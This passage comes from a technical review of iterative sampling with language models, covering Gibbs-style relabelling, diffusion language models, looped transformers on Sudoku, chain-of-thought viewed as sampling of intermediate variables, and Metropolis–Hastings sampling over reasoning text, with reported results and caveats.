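| One pass, random order | 72.0 | 70.6 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| Coherence maximisation | 70.1 | 70.9 | 69.9 | 78.7 |
| Large Language Gibbs | 74.4 | 77.6 | 88.8 | 86.9 |

Coherence maximisation, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, searches for the labels that maximise the product of the model's conditionals. Wang and Cho used the same product, which has the defect of counting dependences more than once. Choi and colleagues left out a consistency check from the original version because the check used the correct labels.

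Running more single passes did not raise their score to that of Gibbs sampling. With Llama on the mathematics task, 100 passes in random order took 27 minutes and scored 79.9%, while Gibbs sampling took 36 minutes and scored 89.0%. But the gain depended on having many claims in the prompt. With only four, OLMo did slightly worse on TruthfulQA with Gibbs sampling than with random-order passes. With instruction-trained models and 64 claims, the advantage of Gibbs sampling shrank to between zero and about two points.

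These scores suggest that the models label claims better in context than in isolation. They don't show that the sampler reached its long-run distribution, because each run lasted only about 35 sweeps and a majority vote can be right long before a chain has mixed.

Choi and colleagues also used the samples as background knowledge for inferring which variables influence which. Llama wrote 200 synthetic records from descriptions of the variables alone, and a separate program inferred a Bayesian network from these and 100 real records. On a network of 11 variables, the inferred graphs differed from the correct one by an average of 25.5 edge changes without synthetic records, 15.5 with records from single passes and 14.0 with records from Gibbs sampling. On three other networks the gains were much smaller, and on the largest, single passes did slightly better than Gibbs sampling. In another case,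 where the variables had names like "C" and "Tu" and took only the values "low" and "high", the synthetic records made the result worse.

### Repairing medical records with ten samples

Komisarczyk and colleagues apply the same idea to tables of patient data that contain errors. They use TabPFN, a transformer trained on many synthetic datasets. It takes a table of examples as part of its input and predicts a missing column without further training, so it can supply a full conditional for any feature.

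Their program redraws each feature of a patient's record given the others, which produces possible corrected versions. It weights each version by how well it matches the recorded values, then averages TabPFN's predictions for the versions. To test the program, the team replaced 25% of all feature values with random ones. They kept ten samples per patient after discarding the first five.

Accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.74 on a breast cancer dataset and from 0.85 to 0.87 on a heart disease dataset. These figures are AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The paper gives a single figure for each score, without error bars, so the gain of 0.02 on heart disease could easily be chance.

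Ten samples are very few. The average of ten independent yes-or-no draws with even odds has a standard error of 0.16. Averaging predicted probabilities is less noisy, but successive samples from a chain are correlated, and weighting them reduces the effective sample size further. If each value has a 25% chance of being wrong, each additional match triples a sample's weight, so a sample with four more matches counts 81 times as much.

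The short run may even help. The team's formula uses the recorded values only in the weights, not in the redraws. A long run would therefore produce records typical of patients in general, few of which would match the patient's own record. A run of 15 samples that starts at that record stays closer to it. The experiment suggests that redrawing doubtful values with TabPFN can help, but it is little evidence that the chain samples from the correct distribution. The claim that it does also assumes that the error rate is known and that TabPFN's conditionals are accurate.

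### Are diffusion language models Gibbs samplers?

Diffusion language models also start with poor text and improve it over many steps. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main types. In masked diffusion, training hides a random share of the tokens and the network learns to restore them, much as in BERT. Generation starts with every token hidden. At each step, the network predicts all the hidden tokens, and the sampler keeps some of the predictions and hides the rest again.

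Standard masked diffusion differs from Gibbs sampling because it never revises a token after revealing it. During training, hidden tokens never become visible again, so the network never learns to correct a visible one. If the program reveals one token at a time, it draws each variable once, in random order, and it samples correctly if every prediction is exact.

Revealing several tokens at once causes errors even if every prediction is exact. The program draws each token from its own marginal, so two linked fields would agree only half the time, as they did with parallel redraws. In text, the result can be a subject and verb that don't agree, such as "she sell".

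*Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures this error without a neural network. The researchers built a Markov chain over 4,096 tokens from web text, in which each token depends only on the one before. Belief propagation gives the exact marginal of every hidden token in such a chain. They fed these marginals to several diffusion samplers and generated texts of 1,024 tokens. With few steps, pairs of adjacent tokens appeared at clearly wrong frequencies. For most samplers, the error disappeared only as the number of steps approached the length of the text. Exact marginals are therefore not enough to sample whole texts correctly in a few parallel steps.

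One remedy is remasking, which hides some revealed tokens again so that the network can replace them. Hiding a single token of a complete text and redrawing it is exactly a Gibbs step. Hiding several and redrawing them independently again loses the dependence among them. The remasking samplers that Tang and colleagues tested also made large errors with few steps.

The other main type, uniform-state diffusion, replaces tokens with random ones during training instead of hiding them. Generation starts from random tokens, and the network may change any token at any step, so it can correct earlier mistakes. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, Google's Gemma Diffusion works this way, while LLaDA and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion use masking and add ways to revise tokens.

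Uniform-state diffusion resembles Gibbs sampling more closely, but it differs in two ways. A Gibbs step ignores the old value of the variable it redraws, whereas a diffusion step uses the old token as evidence, since the noise may not have changed it. A Gibbs step also leaves a fixed target distribution unchanged, while each diffusion step moves the text from a noisier distribution to a less noisy one. The run ends after the last step, so it does not converge to a long-run distribution. In this respect, diffusion is more like simulated annealing.

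### Hidden loops against denoising steps

Sudoku shows why starting from hidden variables can be an advantage. In a complete grid, the other eight cells of a row determine the ninth, so a Gibbs sampler with exact conditionals could never change a cell. Masked diffusion avoids this by filling in an incomplete grid.

*Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (Carballo-Castro, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) adds a second way to iterate. Between one reveal and the next, the network applies the same six layers to its hidden state several times, much as TRM does, while the visible digits stay fixed. Each loop takes as much computation as one denoising step of the ordinary model.

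With ten passes through the layers each, an ordinary model using ten denoising steps produced a valid grid 85.0% of the time, and a looped model using one denoising step with ten loops did so 94.2% of the time. The ordinary model revealed its digits in ten groups and never redrew any, so this compares gradual commitment with hidden iteration and doesn't test Gibbs-style resampling.

The result also depends heavily on training. The looped model began training with ten loops, gradually reduced to one. A model trained with ten loops throughout produced a valid grid only 46.4% of the time in a single step, far below the ordinary model. Combining the two kinds of iteration was also efficient, since three loops in each of five steps, or 15 passes, gave 95.6% valid grids, about what the ordinary model reached with 40 passes.

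Carballo-Castro and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the error of a parallel reveal into two parts. If the step reveals a set U of tokens, p is their true joint distribution and q(i) is the network's prediction for token i, then

KL(p ‖ product of the q(i)) = [sum of H(p(i)) − H(p)] + sum of KL(p(i) ‖ q(i))

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, H is entropy, p(i) is the true marginal of token i, and the sums run over U. The bracket measures how strongly the tokens depend on one another, and for a given set U the only way to reduce it is to reveal fewer tokens at a time. The last sum measures the error in the individual predictions, which more loops can reduce.

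They tested this on puzzles with 48 empty cells whose solutions they could list in full. The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in a valid grid. The last column is for a sampler that uses the exact marginals. A run with 48 steps fills one cell at a time.

| Solutions per puzzle | Denoising steps | 1 loop | 10 loops | Exact marginals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 97.9 | 100 |
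| 1 | 48 | 33.7 | 99.1 | 100 |
| 51–500 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 51–500 | 16 | 27.0 | 61.1 | 64.7 |
| 51–500 | 48 | 48.3 | 95.9 | 100 |

When a puzzle has one solution, the exact marginals give that solution, so a network that computes them well can fill the whole grid at once. Hidden loops help the network compute them, which explains the loops' advantage in the equal-compute test. When a puzzle has dozens of solutions, filling every cell at once fails even with exact marginals, because the digits come from different solutions. The network can avoid this by revealing the cells one by one, but not by running extra loops.

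## Chain-of-thought as sampling of intermediate variables

Large Language Gibbs resamples its earlier answers. Language models more often write a series of intermediate steps, called a chain-of-thought, and then answer once. This improves their answers to many mathematical and logical questions, which is puzzling because the steps add no data beyond the prompt and weights the model would have used to answer immediately.

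The factors of a graphical model already determine every marginal, but finding one takes computation. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that written steps do similar computation for a language model. A training text usually covers a few closely related topics, so the model learns how neighbouring variables affect each other. To relate variables that rarely appear together, it has to chain these local relations. One of their examples is the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names Paris as the capital but typically doesn't describe the city's climate, which is covered on the page for Paris.

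### Chaining two links

Take the chain of three fields without the trap, and suppose the training texts cover fields 1 and 2, or fields 2 and 3, but never fields 1 and 3. A model can learn from them that linked fields agree with probability 0.75. If the first field has the pest, the probability that the third has it is a sum over the two values of x2:

0.75·0.75 + 0.25·0.25 = 0.625

A model that predicts x3 from x1 in one step has no data on that pair and may fall back on 0.5.

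Prystawski and colleagues prove that intermediate steps reduce this error for any pair of non-adjacent variables in a directed chain. Their theorem assumes a learner that minimises its training loss exactly. One part of the loss penalises wrong predictions on the training data, which contain only pairs of adjacent variables. The other part pulls every prediction towards the uniform distribution. For adjacent variables, the learner therefore predicts a mixture of the true conditional distribution, with some weight λ, and the uniform distribution, with weight 1 − λ. For other pairs, only the second part of the loss applies, so the prediction is exactly uniform.

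With λ = 0.9, the learner gives linked fields a probability of 0.725 of agreeing. Chaining two such links gives 0.601, which is much closer to the true value of 0.625 than the direct answer of 0.5. In general, chaining removes a fraction of the direct error equal to the product of the λs along the chain. For 20 links with λ = 0.9, that is only 12%.

The proof also assumes that, for any value of one variable, its conditional probabilities given each value of the other variable add up to 1. This holds for the symmetric links of the fields but not for a pest that is rare everywhere. Prystawski and colleagues can relax the assumption if the learner falls back on the true marginals instead of the uniform distribution. If the true answer is uniform, both methods are exact, so the steps don't improve the estimate.

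### The separation condition

Chaining can also give a wrong answer when every local conditional is right. In the triangle without the trap, any two fields agree with probability 0.833. Chaining from x1 through x2 to x3 gives 0.833² + 0.167² = 0.722, but the correct probability is 0.833, because x1 also affects x3 through a direct link.

The chained sum is exact in general only if the intermediate variables separate the known variable from the target, meaning that once their values are fixed, the known variable gives no further information about the target. In a model with pairwise links, this requires every path between the two to pass through an intermediate variable. Bayesian networks need a more careful rule, d-separation, because two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is known.

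A model could avoid the error in the triangle by using x1 as well as x2 in the last step. When x1 is plus, the probability that x3 is plus is 0.9 if x2 is plus and 0.5 if it isn't, which gives the correct total of 0.833·0.9 + 0.167·0.5 = 0.833. A language model has x1 in its context, but to learn 0.9 and 0.5 from data, it needs texts that cover all three fields, and from those it could have learned to predict x3 from x1 directly.

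### Transformers trained on neighbourhoods

Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea on transformers with 33 million parameters, trained from scratch. They generated Bayesian networks with 100 binary variables and 100 random links, and kept the ten best suited to the test. In each network they chose 25 pairs of variables that were strongly dependent but not directly linked, and made sure the variables in a pair never appeared in the same training sample.

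Each network supplied a million samples. A sample listed the values of a variable chosen at random and of the variables within a random distance of it, except that each value was dropped with probability 0.2. In one control condition, the values came from one network and the neighbourhoods from another, so the variables in a sample often had little influence on each other. In a second control condition, each sample listed nearly all the variables, leaving out one member of each held-out pair.

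The researchers then compared four ways of estimating one member of a held-out pair from the other. The last three averaged over ten samples.

| Method | What the model generates before the target |
|---|---|
| Direct prediction | Nothing |
| Scaffolded generation | Values for a set of variables that separates the pair |
| Free generation | Variables of its own choice, until it produces the target's name |
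| Negative scaffolded generation | Values for the same number of irrelevant variables |

When the samples came from the right neighbourhoods, free and scaffolded generation were significantly more accurate than direct prediction, and generating irrelevant variables didn't help. Free generation did as well as scaffolded generation, although the variables it generated separated the pair only 70% of the time. With the wrong neighbourhoods, its variables separated the pair 34% of the time. When the samples listed nearly all the variables, free generation was hardly better than direct prediction.

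Direct prediction was nearly exact for strongly dependent pairs that the researchers had not held out, with a mean squared error of 0.004 after training on the right neighbourhoods. A transformer trained on complete samples, with no pairs held out, could also learn the distant relations directly, but it needed about 650 million training tokens to match the accuracy that free generation reached after about 200 million tokens of local samples.

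Prystawski and colleagues report that when direct prediction fails, it tends towards the marginals, though their theorem doesn't explain this tendency. Their figures support the claim for models trained on the wrong neighbourhoods, where the mean squared difference between the direct answers and the marginals was 0.02 to 0.03. For models trained on the right neighbourhoods it was about 0.115, almost as large as for free generation, so those models were not simply giving the marginals.

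### Evidence since 2023

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B. After fine-tuning on invented facts in separate documents, the model completely failed to combine two of them without a chain-of-thought. It had some success without one when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, show that the benefit of chain-of-thought also depends on the steps. They model a problem as a sequence of T random steps and ask how many worked examples are needed to identify the most likely final state. Direct inference counts only the final states in the examples, whereas chain-of-thought counts the transitions at every step. The number of examples needed grows with 1/margin², where the margin is the gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best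 outcomes.

In a chain of fields, the margin over one link is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and each further link halves it. Over ten links, the margin is about 0.001, so direct counting needs roughly 260,000 times as many examples as counting a single link. If all T steps follow the same rule, each example provides T observations of that rule, which reduces the number of examples needed by a further factor of about T.

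This second saving disappears when the steps follow different rules, and the margins can then favour direct inference. In one case from the paper, the smallest margin of a single step is 0.2, but the two steps combined have a margin of 0.28. On margins alone, chain-of-thought would need about twice as many examples as direct inference. The analysis assumes a simple counting rule, so we can learn little from it about how a trained transformer uses its examples.

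### Forward samples and averages

A single chain-of-thought is a forward sample, like the top-down draws from a Bayesian network without evidence. The model draws each token once and never changes it. Belief propagation's message to x3 would include both values of x2 with their weights, whereas a written chain contains only one. A Gibbs sampler would resample x2 given x3. Because a forward sample never revisits a variable, it has no fixed point or mixing time, and sampling stops when the text ends.

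If x1 is plus, a single chain estimates the probability that x3 is plus as 0.75 when it draws x2 as plus, and as 0.25 otherwise. The average over many chains approaches 0.625, which makes it a Monte Carlo version of the sum over x2. Sampling suits text because an intermediate step can take too many values for a message to list.

An estimate from only a few samples may be worse than a constant guess. The estimate from one chain has a variance of 0.047, three times the squared error of always answering 0.5. Averaging three chains would only match that guess's expected error, and averaging four would beat it. In Prystawski and colleagues' transformers, generating intermediate variables was likewise worse than direct prediction with one or two samples and better with more than three.

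For language models, the usual form of averaging is self-consistency, which samples several chains and takes the most common answer. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the written reasoning z as a hidden variable:

P(answer | question) = Σ over z of P(z | question)·P(answer | z, question)

They interpret self-consistency as a Monte Carlo method for finding the most likely answer under this sum, which can differ from the answer that the most likely chain gives. Suppose a model can write three chains, one with probability 0.4 that ends in answer A and two with probability 0.3 each that end in answer B. The most likely chain gives A, but B has a total probability of 0.6. A vote among 25 samples picks B about 85% of the time. Voting can't correct a bias in the model's distribution. In the triangle, averaging more chains of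 pairwise steps only brings the estimate closer to 0.722.

### Written steps against hidden loops

Looped transformers also spend extra computation on an answer, but in a hidden state instead of text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares the two on problems made of many small operations. A written chain can carry out one operation per step, so its length grows with the number of operations. A loop can carry out at once all operations that don't depend on one another, so the number of loops grows only with the longest sequence of dependent operations. For example, adding 64 numbers in pairs takes 63 additions but only six rounds.

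This requires a network whose size grows with the number of operations, and the theory allows a different network for every input length. It also assumes that the number of operations grows at most polynomially with the input length, and that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of that length. Xu and Sato prove that loops are strictly more powerful for the same number of iterations, when that number is a power of the logarithm of the input length, but their proof assumes that somewhat deeper circuits can solve problems that shallower ones can't.

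They count one loop as one written step, although a loop recomputes the whole sequence, because they expect the two to take similar time on parallel hardware. An earlier version, *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025), left a comparison of arithmetic operation counts to future work. The table gives the accuracy of trained networks in per cent.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 64 written steps |
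|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 group elements | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Finding whether two nodes of a graph are connected | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 94.8 |

Loops needed far fewer iterations, although 64 written steps were slightly more accurate on two of the tasks.

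Xu and Sato's second result gives written chains the advantage in approximate counting. It covers problems in which fixing part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, as fixing one variable of a logical formula does. A written chain samples its intermediate tokens, so it can carry out a randomised algorithm. A looped transformer, as they define it, makes random choices only when it outputs a token, and the loops between outputs are deterministic. If some of these counting problems have fast randomised approximations but no fast deterministic ones, a sampled chain can approximate counts that no looped transformer can in polynomially many loops. The same holds for sampling solutions nearly uniformly.

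That assumption is doubtful, because most complexity theorists expect that any fast randomised algorithm has a deterministic counterpart that is at most polynomially slower. If they are right, the separation disappears, although sampling could still be much faster in practice. The theorem also assumes deterministic loops, so it doesn't cover the recursive networks that add noise to their state after every pass.

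Xu and Sato also trained networks to sample valid colourings of a graph, in which linked nodes must have different colours. The chain-of-thought models, which were trained on written-out steps of known algorithms, came closer to a uniform distribution than the looped models, which kept returning to a smaller set of colourings. The fast algorithm they cite for this problem is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. A chain-of-thought can therefore contain a run of a sampler similar to Gibbs sampling, even though the model never revises earlier text.

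### Markov chains over reasoning text

A program can also revise the text itself. Phan and colleagues needed samples of reasoning that led to a known correct answer, which forward sampling can't provide directly because the answer comes after the reasoning. They used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes a new state and accepts or rejects it with a probability that leaves the target distribution unchanged. Gibbs sampling is a special case that accepts every proposal.

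One training method stores one piece of reasoning for each training question. At each step it samples new reasoning from the model and replaces the stored reasoning if the new sample ends in the correct answer. If the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, a replacement happens once every 20 samples on average. Training on the stored reasoning typically improved accuracy on school mathematics and other reasoning tasks more than STaR, an earlier method that also trains on a model's own successful reasoning. The method checks only the answer, so it also accepts faulty reasoning that ends in the correct answer.

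*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses Metropolis–Hastings to answer questions without training or known answers. Its target, the power distribution, gives each complete text a weight of p^α, where p is the text's probability under the model and α is usually 4. With α = 4, this is the same as sampling whole texts at a temperature of 1/4.

Lowering the temperature one token at a time gives a different result from sharpening complete chains. In the example with three chains, suppose the first word decides between A and B, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Sharpening these probabilities with α = 4 reduces A's to 0.16, but sharpening the three complete chains raises it to 0.61, because A's single chain is more likely than either chain for B. The power distribution can therefore favour the opposite answer from self-consistency, because it gives extra weight to individually probable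 texts, while self-consistency sums over all texts that reach the same answer. Whether this helps depends on how well a text's probability predicts that it is correct.

The program writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it tries ten revisions. Each time, it picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the result. Producing an average answer of 679 tokens this way takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math, accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 49.6% to 74.8%. Reinforcement learning on similar problems gave 78.5%. But sampling token by token at a low temperature, with no Markov chain, reached 69.0%.

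Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, argue that this sampler mixes slowly because an early choice, such as which proof strategy to use, determines most of what follows. If that choice comes at token 10 of a 680-token text, only about one random cut in 68 goes back far enough to change it. Their version cuts more often where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. On average, 63% of the 16 rewrites from such a position had distinct answers, against 47% for positions with little or no jump.

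They also prove that the number of steps needed for mixing grows with the number of decisions in a text rather than with its length. The proof assumes that all lines of reasoning are about equally likely and that uncertainty jumps only at real decisions. The table gives their percentage accuracies for Qwen2.5-Math. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and AIME contains olympiad-style mathematics problems.

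| Method | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50.1 | 29.0 | 4.8 |
| Low temperature | 68.3 | 33.1 | 6.4 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 78.9 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, random cuts | 73.1 | 32.4 | 9.5 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, cuts at jumps | 79.0 | 34.1 | 13.1 |

Some of the gain could come from generating more text. Zhou and colleagues checked this by giving ordinary and low-temperature sampling as many tokens as their own sampler and keeping the answer with the highest average log-probability. Their sampler beat ordinary sampling in all six comparisons and low-temperature sampling in five. As with Large Language Gibbs, the scores don't show that the chain reached its target distribution. Karan and Du found that accuracy stopped rising after about ten steps per block, but a chain stuck in one line of reasoning would also stop improving.

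Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also concentrate the revisions where the model is uncertain. They report that their sampler runs up to 12.6 times faster than the original, with the best or tied-best accuracy in five of nine settings. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) describes another remedy, a second Markov chain that runs alongside the main one with a lower power α. The second chain moves more easily between lines of reasoning, and the two chains occasionally swap texts, so the main chain can reach a new line of reasoning without passing through the improbable texts in between.
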